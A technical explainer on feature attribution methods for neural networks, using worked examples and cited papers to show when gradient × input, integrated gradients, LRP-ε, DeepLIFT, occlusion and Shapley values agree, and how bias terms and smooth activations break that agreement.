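# Why attribution methods that agree on simple networks disagree on real ones: biases, normalization, softmax and attention

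## When different attribution methods give the same answer

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, an attribution method gives each pixel a number meant to measure how much that pixel contributed to the score for, say, "cat". For a language model, it does the same for each word of the text. People use these numbers to check what a model relies on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied attribution to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and found that the scores were concentrated on spots that look like lesions.

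Attribution methods can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows a pixel's true contribution to a prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and they often disagree about the same prediction. But several of them provably give identical results on certain simplified networks, even though they start from quite different ideas. Most image and language networks in use violate at least one of the conditions these proofs require, so we need to state the conditions exactly before we can explain what goes wrong in real networks.

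### Six ways to score a feature

The input is x = (x₁, …, x_d), and f(x) is the one output under study, usually a logit, which is the raw score of a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. A basic network computes f in layers. Each unit j takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias) to get zⱼ, and applies a nonlinear activation function σ to zⱼ. In this literature, σ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

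Gradient × Input (GI) multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

GIᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Multiplying each derivative by its input changes what the attribution measures. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor who has put 100,000 dollars into one investment and 1,000 into another, with a forecast total capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an additional dollar would earn more in the second investment. The products, 105,000 and 10,000, show that the first investment contributes more to the total of 115,000. All the methods below aim to measure this kind of contribution.

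The derivative at x can mislead when the function has levelled off there, because it is close to zero even though the feature may have strongly affected the output before that point. Integrated Gradients (IG), introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to x. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros.

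IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice a sum of 20 to 300 gradients approximates the integral, which makes IG that many times as expensive as GI.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It assigns the whole score f(x) to the output unit as "relevance", then splits each unit's relevance among the units below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to the sum. The variant LRP-ε uses the rule

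Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

where xᵢ is now the value of unit i in the lower layer, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Since zⱼ includes the bias bⱼ, part of the relevance goes to the bias and never reaches a feature.

DeepLIFT also goes backward. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, introduced it because a ReLU that is switched off has a gradient of zero, even in cases where its being off makes a difference to the output. The method runs the network on x and on a reference input, and notes how far each unit's value has moved between the two runs. On the way back it replaces the derivative of each activation function by an average slope,

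(σ(z) − σ(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's value on the reference input. (This is DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule; a later version added another.) At the bottom, the accumulated product of weights and slopes multiplies the feature's change from its reference value.

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, needs no derivatives at all. It sets one feature to its baseline value, here zero, runs the network again and records the drop:

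Occᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. One starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one after another, noting how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes. The score is the average of that change over all possible orders. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the equivalent sum over subsets S of the other features:

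φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. An exact computation takes 2^d runs of the network, where d is the number of features, so more than about twenty features call for approximation.

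### Properties of methods and of networks

A method satisfies conservation, or completeness, when its scores add up to the quantity it explains, which is f(x) − f(x′) for methods with a baseline and f(x) for those without one. IG satisfies it because integrating the gradients along a path from x′ to x gives f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values satisfy it because the changes in f as features are added in any one order sum to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages over all orders do too. GI and occlusion do not guarantee it. LRP requires conservation at every layer, so the relevance entering a layer equals the relevance leaving it, counting the shares that go to the biases.

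An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives the same scores for two networks that compute the same function. GI, IG, occlusion and Shapley values are implementation invariant because they depend only on the function's values and derivatives. LRP and DeepLIFT work through the internal units, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks whose scores differ under each method.

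Two properties of the network itself do most of the work in the proofs. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by any positive α multiplies the output by αᵏ:

f(αx) = αᵏ f(x)

ReLU is homogeneous of degree 1, because multiplying z by any positive number multiplies ReLU(z) by the same number. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) show in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that other common parts of an image network also have this property, including average pooling, max pooling, and fully connected and convolutional layers without biases. Any chain of such parts has it too. Adding a bias breaks the property, because ax + b equals b at zero, where a function homogeneous of degree 1 must equal 0. Deleting every bias from such a network therefore makes the whole network homogeneous of degree 1.

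A function is locally affine at x if, in some neighbourhood of x, it equals a fixed weighted sum of the features plus a constant c. ReLU networks, with or without biases, are locally affine except at points where a unit switches between on and off, because anywhere else a small enough change in x leaves the same units on. Local affinity and homogeneity don't imply each other. The product x₁x₂ is homogeneous of degree 2 but nowhere locally affine, while ax + b with b ≠ 0 is affine everywhere but not homogeneous.

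With these terms one can lay out the results as a rough ladder, in which more and more methods join the agreement.

| Agreement | Condition that guarantees it | Are biases allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| GI = LRP-ε | ReLU is the only nonlinearity and ε is negligible | Yes |
| LRP-ε = DeepLIFT with a zero baseline | Every activation function has σ(0) = 0 | No |
| GI = IG with a zero baseline | The network is homogeneous of degree 1 | Not in general |
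| Occlusion and Shapley values join them | The network is linear, or behaves so between baseline and input | Yes, if it still behaves so |

### Euler's identity and the link between GI and IG

Take the definition f(αx) = αᵏ f(x) and differentiate both sides with respect to α. By the chain rule,

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = k αᵏ⁻¹ f(x)

At α = 1 the left side is the sum of the GI scores, so

Σᵢ GIᵢ = k · f(x)

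By Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, the GI scores in a network of degree 1 sum exactly to the output, and computing them takes one backward pass. In a network of degree 2, they sum to twice the output. In a network of degree 0, where rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, they sum to zero no matter how large the output is.

The identity fixes the total. To get the individual scores, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth use the same definition, and the step that matters is to differentiate with respect to xᵢ in place of α. That gives α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x), and after dividing by α,

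∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

So along the straight line from zero to x the gradient keeps its direction and changes only in length. The integral in IG then has nothing left to average except a power of α:

IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = GIᵢ / k

Hesse and colleagues state this for every k of at least 1. Summing over the features gives Euler's identity, because IG's scores add up to f(x) − f(0), and f(0) is zero here. For example, the product x₁x₂ has degree 2 and equals 1 at the point (1, 1). Its GI scores there are (1, 1), which add up to 2, while its IG scores are (½, ½), which add up to the output. At degree 1 the factor 1/k disappears and the two methods coincide, so one gradient computation can replace up to 300. Hesse and colleagues wanted to use IG scores inside the training loop, where this saves considerable computation. On image classifiers trained without biases, they found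 the two sets of scores nearly identical.

The result depends on the zero baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for the same function x₁x₂ and input (1, 1), moving the baseline from zero to (1, 0) changes IG from (½, ½) to (0, 1). The result also requires the gradient to exist at x. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 1). There, x₁ = x₂ along the whole path from zero, so the gradient doesn't exist on the path and IG is undefined. This is rare for a homogeneous function and a zero baseline, because if the gradient exists at x, the formula above gives it everywhere else on the line.

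Homogeneity is sufficient but not necessary for gradient × input (GI) and integrated gradients (IG) to agree. The affine function ax + b is not homogeneous when b is nonzero, but its gradient is constant, so both methods give ax. In a deeper network, a bias moves the points at which units switch on and off, so the gradient can change along the path from zero to x and the two methods can disagree.

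### When backward rules turn into gradients

LRP-ε is defined without derivatives, so its agreement with GI is more surprising. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this agreement in 2016, and Ancona and colleagues recast the proof in a form that also covers DeepLIFT.

Consider a unit j with output aⱼ = σ(zⱼ), and suppose its relevance has the form Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ for some number cⱼ. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the output itself and cⱼ is 1. If ε is small enough to ignore, the rule hands the unit below

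Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · (σ(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · cⱼ

The result is again a value times a number, so the same argument applies at each layer down to the input. The number follows the ordinary chain rule, except that the ratio σ(z)/z replaces the derivative σ′(z). This is Ancona and colleagues' first proposition. Their second is the equivalent result for DeepLIFT, where the average slope (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄) replaces the derivative and the factor in front is xᵢ − x̄ᵢ. GI, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT are thus one algorithm with three choices of slope, and whether they agree depends on whether those slopes agree.

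For ReLU, the ratio σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative. LRP-ε therefore equals GI if ReLU is the only nonlinearity, which is the first half of their third proposition.

This argument also holds for networks with biases. The bias is part of zⱼ, which appears once in the denominator of the rule and once inside σ, and for an active ReLU the two cancel. Sarpong and Commey, summarising the same theorem, say that it holds only for networks without biases. The original proofs don't need this restriction, as long as the biases stay in the denominators. The equality does fail for versions of LRP that leave them out. LRP-ε with biases in the denominators therefore inherits implementation invariance from the gradient on any ReLU network, so LRP can give equivalent ReLU networks different scores only under another version of the rule.

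The condition on ε matters because ε changes the slope of an active ReLU from 1 to z/(z + ε). With ε = 0.01, a unit with z = 1 loses about one per cent of the attribution passing through it, but a unit with z = 0.01 loses half, and these losses compound from layer to layer. If ε is large enough to visibly change the attributions, they no longer equal GI.

The second half of the third proposition compares LRP-ε with DeepLIFT. Their slopes, σ(z)/z and (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), are equal when z̄ and σ(z̄) are both zero. This holds at every unit if the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and its activation functions satisfy σ(0) = 0. ReLU and tanh meet this last condition, but the logistic sigmoid does not, because it equals ½ at zero.

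In a ReLU network without biases, GI, IG, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT give the same scores. In other networks, DeepLIFT is still a one-step approximation to IG, and Ancona and colleagues often found it to be a close one in their tests.

### Why occlusion and Shapley values ask for more

Occlusion and Shapley values don't match the other methods on the same networks, as a single unit with two inputs shows. Let f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with no bias, at the input (2, 1), where the output is 1.

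The unit is on, so the gradient is (1, −1) and GI gives (2, −1). On the line from zero to the input, x₁ exceeds x₂, so the gradient is constant and IG also gives (2, −1). LRP-ε and DeepLIFT give the same scores. For occlusion, setting x₁ to zero switches the unit off and lowers the output from 1 to 0, while setting x₂ to zero raises it from 1 to 2, so the scores are (1, −1). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding x₂ then lowers it to 1. Adding x₂ first leaves the output at 0, and adding x₁ then raises it to 1. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

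| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI, IG, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The methods give three different answers, even though the function is homogeneous of degree 1 and locally affine at the input, because they evaluate f at different points. GI uses only x, and IG uses the line from the baseline to x. Occlusion and Shapley values use the corners of the box between the baseline and x, which here include (0, 1), where the unit is off. Homogeneity relates the values of f along a line through the origin, but it doesn't relate them to the values at corners off that line.

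Conservation can't determine which answer is right, because IG and the Shapley value both satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same disagreement for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), which is also homogeneous of degree 1. IG gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, because it determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Although they were arguing for IG, they conceded that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

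*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits f(x) − f(x′) into the effect each feature has by itself and the interaction effects that appear only when several features are present together. In the ReLU example, x₁ alone contributes 2, x₂ alone contributes 0, and together they contribute 1, so the interaction effect is −1. Occlusion assigns the full −1 to each feature, so its attributions don't sum to f(x) − f(x′). The Shapley value divides the −1 equally between the two features, and IG assigns all of it to x₂.

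Deng and colleagues show that, for smooth functions, integrated gradients (IG) divides each interaction term among its features in proportion to their powers. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion gives (1, 1), the Shapley value gives (½, ½) and IG gives (⅔, ⅓). Gradient × input gives (2, 1), and dividing these scores by the function's degree, 3, gives the IG scores, as expected for a homogeneous function.

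When a function has no interactions between its inputs, IG, occlusion and Shapley values must agree, even if the function is strongly curved. For x₁² + x₂ at (3, 1), all three give (9, 1), while GI gives (18, 1). The ladder is therefore not strict, because methods near its top can still agree with each other when a method lower down gives a different answer.

Ancona and colleagues say that a method has Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the change in output from removing the whole set. Occlusion has this property for n = 1 by construction, and conservation is the case where n is the total number of features. Their fourth proposition is that GI, IG, LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and occlusion have the property for all n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand, and that all five then give the same scores. The "if" direction holds because,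 when f = Σ aᵢxᵢ + c, every slope is constant and all five methods return aᵢxᵢ. The Shapley value, which the proposition doesn't cover, is also aᵢxᵢ, because switching on feature i changes the output by that amount whatever the order in which features are switched on.

The "only if" holds only under a loose reading of "behaves linearly". Its proof assumes that a nonlinear model contains some pair of features whose joint removal differs from the sum of their separate removals. ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is nonlinear but has no such pair, and all six methods agree on it. A safer statement is that if f is affine on the whole box between the zero baseline and x, then GI, IG, occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores at x. Agreement therefore depends on the input as well as the network. If the input in the ReLU(x₁ − x₂) example changes from (2, 1) to (2, −1), the unit stays on throughout the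 box, and all six methods return (2, 1).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study how much attribution methods can disagree when a model is only roughly linear. They consider any method that is conserving, gives zero to features the function ignores, and is linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. The model f is the sum of its linear approximation at some point x₀ and a remainder. On the linear part, these axioms require each feature's score to be its slope times its change from the baseline, so all disagreement between such methods comes from the remainder. For inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the vector of the remainder's scores has a length of at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of f, and L is a constant specific to the method.

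The bound is tight for a linear model, where M is zero, but it guarantees little for real networks. It grows with the number of features, and a ReLU's curvature is all at its kink, so the curvature of any smooth approximation rises without limit as the approximation improves. The bound also assumes that small changes in a function's values cause only small changes in the scores. This is true of Shapley values but not of IG, which depends on derivatives. For example, the function sin(n(x₁ − x₂))/n shrinks towards zero as n grows, but its IG scores at (1, 1) remain (1, −1).

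Attribution methods that agree on a linear model can disagree on a model with one hidden layer. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained two small classifiers to detect the sentiment of film reviews from internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. For the linear classifier, GI, IG and Shapley scores were identical, as the algebra implies. For the other, which had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, the rank correlations between the sizes of the methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Part of that disagreement may come from the Shapley scores, which were approximate in this case.

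The same experiment shows why agreement between methods doesn't prove that their scores are correct. Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". All three methods had given the same scores for the linear classifier, but those scores correlated only weakly with the size of the shifts (0.26) and not detectably with their direction (−0.05). The scores explain the classifier, while the intervention tests GPT-2, so the weak correlations may reflect a poor match between the two rather than incorrect scores. The methods' perfect agreement did not reveal the problem in either case.

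### One component, one broken agreement

Each agreement between methods depends on its own condition, so a change to the network can break one agreement and leave another intact. In a ReLU network with biases, GI still equals LRP-ε, but GI is no longer guaranteed to equal IG, nor LRP-ε to equal DeepLIFT. In a tanh network without biases, LRP-ε equals DeepLIFT because tanh passes through the origin, but GI differs from both because the derivative of tanh at z differs from the ratio tanh(z)/z. So for biases, smooth activations, normalization layers and attention, we need to ask which agreements each one breaks, rather than whether attribution methods agree on the network as a whole.

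## Bias terms

A ReLU network with biases is no longer homogeneous, but it is still locally affine. GI and LRP-ε therefore still agree, but both can differ from IG, by enough in some cases to reverse which of two features looks more important.

### A network with two units

Let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 3) + ReLU(x₂). At the input (4, 2), the output is 1 + 2 = 3. Both units are on, so near this input f equals x₁ + x₂ − 3, which is affine but not homogeneous. Doubling the input to (8, 4) raises the output from 3 to 9 instead of 6.

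The gradient is (1, 1), so GI gives (4, 2). LRP-ε assigns relevance 1 to the first unit and 2 to the second. In the first unit z is 4 − 3 = 1, so x₁ receives (4/1) · 1 = 4 and the bias receives (−3/1) · 1 = −3. The second unit passes its 2 to x₂. LRP-ε therefore also gives the features (4, 2), and the bias's −3 accounts for the difference between their sum, 6, and the total relevance, 3.

On the line from zero to (4, 2), the first unit switches on three quarters of the way along, when x₁ passes 3. The average gradient for x₁ is therefore ¼, and IG gives (1, 2). DeepLIFT computes the same ¼ as a slope, because the unit's weighted sum rises from −3 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, and removing x₂ lowers it by 2. The features don't interact, so occlusion and Shapley values both give (1, 2).

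| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI | 4 | 2 | no score | 6 |
| LRP-ε | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| IG, DeepLIFT, occlusion, Shapley value | 1 | 2 | no score | 3 |

GI and LRP-ε give x₁ twice the score of x₂, while the other four methods give it half the score of x₂. The difference comes from the threshold of 3 that x₁ must exceed before it affects the output. IG deducts the threshold from the score of x₁, while GI and LRP-ε treat it as a property of the network and do not deduct it. Their score of 4 for x₁ is defensible as the amount x₁ adds to the sum, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing x₁, which would lower the output by only 1.

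A bias can't produce this reversal in a single neuron. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at the same input, GI again gives (4, 2). The unit switches on halfway along the path, so IG and DeepLIFT both give (2, 1). All the features pass through the same ReLU, so the bias rescales their scores by the same factor. The order changes in the two-unit network because each feature has its own ReLU, with a factor of ¼ for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

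### An exact account of the output

Suppose we multiply the input and every bias of a ReLU network by the same positive α. Every weighted sum is then α times as large, and so is every unit's output:

f(αx; αb) = α · f(x; b)

The network is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 in its inputs and biases taken together, and Euler's identity gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved this by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. They call the terms of the second sum bias-gradients, and the input gradients and bias-gradients together the full-gradient. In the two-unit network, the identity is 3 = 4 + 2 − 3.

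LRP-ε leaves exactly these amounts with the biases. An active unit with relevance aⱼcⱼ gives its bias the share (bⱼ/zⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ. Since aⱼ = zⱼ, this share equals bⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to bⱼ. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) writes the bias as the weight from an additional unit whose value is always 1, which makes the bias's share easier to see.

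The biases' share of the score can be large. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, multiplied activations by gradients and summed the products at each layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, whose biases come largely from batch normalization. The class score for a photograph of a gazelle was 18.3, but the layer sums were far from that, and many were negative.

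The bias share changes with the input, because the input decides which units are on and so which biases reach the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the bias part of a network alone classified more than 30 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. With 100 classes, guessing would get about one per cent.

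### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no map with one score per feature can have two properties that both seem reasonable.

Weak dependence means that within any region of input space where f is a single affine function w·x + b, the map S can depend on w and b but not on where x lies. The plain gradient satisfies this. Completeness means that there is one fixed function φ, which must use the map, such that φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every f and x. This is looser than conservation because the scores don't have to add up to any particular value.

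The proof takes four steps:

1. Fix the regions and consider all functions that are affine on each of them. With D features, such a function has D weights and one bias in a given region, or D + 1 numbers.
2. By weak dependence, these D + 1 numbers determine the map throughout the region. The map itself has only D numbers, so two different pairs (w, b) and (w′, b′) must produce the same map.
3. By completeness, φ computes the output from the map and x alone. Both functions therefore have the same output at every x in the region.
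4. Two affine functions that are equal throughout an open region have the same weights and the same bias, which contradicts step 2.

Step 2 requires the map to change continuously with w and b, which the proof doesn't state. Without this assumption, a map could pack D + 1 numbers into D, for example by interleaving their digits. Practical methods don't do this, so the omission matters little.

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the argument to maps that explain f(x) − f(x′) using a second map at the baseline x′. The argument fails when the network has no biases or when x and x′ lie in the same region. In both cases, bias terms contribute nothing to the difference in output, so the gradients at the two points are enough to recover it.

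How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. IG is complete, so it can't satisfy weak dependence, and Srinivas and Fleuret regard the consequences as counterintuitive. In the two-unit network, for example, IG gives (1, 2) at (4, 2) and (5, 2) at (8, 2), so the ranking reverses although the gradient is (1, 1) at both points. The reversal would be a fault if the scores were meant to measure sensitivity, but it is correct for a measure of contribution, since x₁ adds 5 to the output at (8, 2). Even for f = 2x, which has no bias, the contribution of x grows with x and so violates weak dependence. The theorem rules out a single map that serves both purposes, and methods like IG were meant only to measure contribution.

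### What to do with the bias share

There are four main ways to treat the bias share.

| Treatment | Result for the two-unit network | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unattributed (GI) | (4, 2) | The scores miss the output by 3, with no sign of why |
| Absorb it in the denominator (LRP-ε) | (4, 2), with −3 left at the bias | The feature scores are those of GI and still don't sum to the output |
| Spread it over the inputs (LRP without biases in the denominators) | (1, 2) | The scores depend on the wiring and can become enormous |
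| Report it separately (full-gradient) | (4, 2) and −3 | There is one extra number per bias, and none of them belongs to a feature |

Spreading the bias reproduces the IG scores here, but it can give very large scores when the weighted inputs nearly cancel. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) at (2, 1.9), the output is 1.1 but the weighted inputs add up to only 0.1, so dividing by their sum gives scores of 22 and −20.9. The rule also breaks implementation invariance. If one unit computes x₁ + x₂ + 1 at (1, 1), the scores are (1.5, 1.5). If a lower layer first computes x₁ + 1 and passes x₂ along unchanged, and a second layer adds the two, the function is the same but the scores are (2, 1).

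Reporting the biases separately avoids both problems, but it can leave no attribution for the features. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1 and no longer changes with x. The full-gradient attributes the whole output to the outer bias. IG with a zero baseline attributes it to x, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the full-gradient result because it needs no baseline, but a user who wants to know whether x mattered will probably prefer the IG result.

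A network can also have thousands of biases or more, too many to read one by one. In a convolutional network, however, each bias acts at every position of the image, so its bias-gradients form a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method takes absolute values of these pictures and of the GI scores, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. The result is again a single map, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. The map also leaves out the signs of the scores and the biases of the fully connected layers.

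FullGrad still did well in tests that Srinivas and Fleuret ran in 2019. When they blacked out the pixels that each method rated least important, the output of a VGG-16 image classifier changed less with FullGrad than with IG, the plain gradient or two other methods. The biases may not explain this result, because Grabska-Barwińska found in 2020 that maps made from a VGG-16's hidden activations identified the important regions better than maps made from its biases, at every layer. Adding up the activation maps of just the top three layers also beat a version of FullGrad that combined the biases layer by layer. This suggests that FullGrad benefits more from combining layers than from accounting exactly for the output. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to adapt FullGrad to text or tables.

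### Output at the zero input

With biases, a network can produce a nonzero output when every feature is zero. IG, DeepLIFT and Shapley values distribute only f(x) − f(x′), so with a zero baseline they leave out f(0). If we add a bias of 5 to the two-unit network's output, the output at (4, 2) rises to 8, but IG still gives (1, 2). LRP-ε starts from the full 8 and assigns 5 of it to the new bias.

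*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) frames attribution as explaining a difference from a reference. Its linear model of diabetes progression has an intercept of 154.15, close to the average outcome in the data. Scores with a zero baseline would explain why one patient's prediction differs from 154.15, which is arguably more useful than explaining the whole prediction.

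A network's output at zero can differ from its bias share at x. In the original two-unit network, f(0) is 0 because both units are off or at zero there, but the bias share at (4, 2) is −3. A zero output for a zero input therefore doesn't show that the biases contribute nothing at other inputs.

### Moving the zero point

Biases also make it possible to change what zero means without changing any prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network for the shifted images. If the shift is a vector m, replacing each first-layer bias b by b − w·m cancels it:

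w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks are identical after the first layer's weighted sums, so they make the same predictions and have the same gradients. But GI, LRP and IG with a zero baseline gave different scores for the two networks. IG with a black image as its baseline gave the same scores for both, because the darkest pixel value had shifted with the data.

The black baseline also failed when the shift differed from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues derived a shift from a drawing of a cat, and the attributions for a digit then showed the cat. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

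The two-unit network shows this effect. Shifting its input by (−3, −1) changes (4, 2) to (1, 1). With the biases adjusted to compensate, the function is ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂ + 1), and its output is still 3. GI changes from (4, 2) to (1, 1), and IG with a zero baseline changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The old baseline (0, 0) is (−3, −1) in the new coordinates, and IG from that baseline still gives (1, 2).

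The standard reply to Kindermans and colleagues is that the baseline is a data point, so it has to change with the data. Sundararajan and Najmi call the underlying requirement affine scale invariance and illustrate it with a temperature, which should receive the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that IG and the Shapley value both meet this requirement when the input, the baseline and the function change together.

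Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, made the same reply to the experiment itself and confirmed that moving the zero baseline restores the IG scores after a uniform shift. Tan also reported that moving the baseline did not restore the scores after a cross-shaped shift. Exact IG can't fail this way, because the 2011 proof handles one feature at a time and so allows a different shift for each pixel. An implementation detail is a more likely cause.

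The reply works for IG, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, but it requires the user to choose which input represents absence. It doesn't work for GI or LRP-ε because they have no baseline to change, so their scores depend on which input value the data format encodes as zero.

### Networks without biases

Removing the biases would solve these problems for a ReLU network, and image classifiers can often work without them. Some language models also have no biases in their linear layers, but that alone doesn't make them homogeneous. The proof by Hesse and colleagues also requires every activation and pooling function to be homogeneous of degree 1, and the smooth activations, normalization layers and softmax of a typical transformer are not.

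Srinivas and Fleuret show why smooth activations cause problems similar to those caused by bias parameters. Near a given z, a smooth activation σ is approximately a line with slope σ′(z) and intercept σ(z) − z · σ′(z). They call this intercept an implicit bias. It is zero for ReLU but generally nonzero for a smooth activation, even in a network without bias parameters.

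## Smooth activations, pooling and multiplicative gates

At a single unit, LRP-ε's ratio σ(z)/z and GI's slope σ′(z) differ by the activation function's implicit bias divided by z:

σ(z)/z − σ′(z) = [σ(z) − z · σ′(z)] / z

The two are equal for ReLU and for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. If the implicit bias is zero everywhere, the function must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero, so it cannot be a smooth curve.

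### Slopes and ratios

The table compares common activations at z = 1. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smoothed ReLU. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the logistic sigmoid of z, and GELU multiplies z by the standard normal cumulative distribution function of z.

| Activation | Value at 0 | Slope (GI) | Ratio (LRP-ε) | Average slope from 0 (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
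| tanh | 0 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GELU | 0 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.62 |

For tanh the ratio exceeds the slope because the function levels off. At z = 3 the slope is only 0.01 but the ratio is 0.33, so LRP-ε passes down about 34 times as much as GI. The ratio equals the average derivative between 0 and z, so LRP-ε, DeepLIFT and IG agree exactly on a single tanh unit without a bias. Even so, Ancona and colleagues found in 2017 that GI came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did in a fully connected tanh network for handwritten digits.

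LRP-ε becomes unstable near z = 0 with sigmoid and softplus because their output there is not zero. For the sigmoid, the ratio of output to z is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, although the output hardly changes. Take f = sigmoid(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1.99), where the output is 0.5025. LRP-ε gives scores of about 100.5 and −100. GI and IG both give about 0.5 and −0.4975, which sum to 0.0025, the amount by which the output exceeds its value at zero. The remaining ½ comes from neither input, but LRP-ε shares it between them in proportion to their contributions to z, which nearly cancel.

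The stabilizer ε limits the ratio to about ½/ε, so the scores depend on a constant chosen for numerical convenience. The problem doesn't arise when σ(0) = 0, because the ratio tends to the finite slope σ′(0). Ancona and colleagues tested digit classifiers with four activation functions by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. They found that LRP-ε failed with sigmoid and softplus, where its scores were concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that the unbounded ratio was the cause, and the example above supports this.

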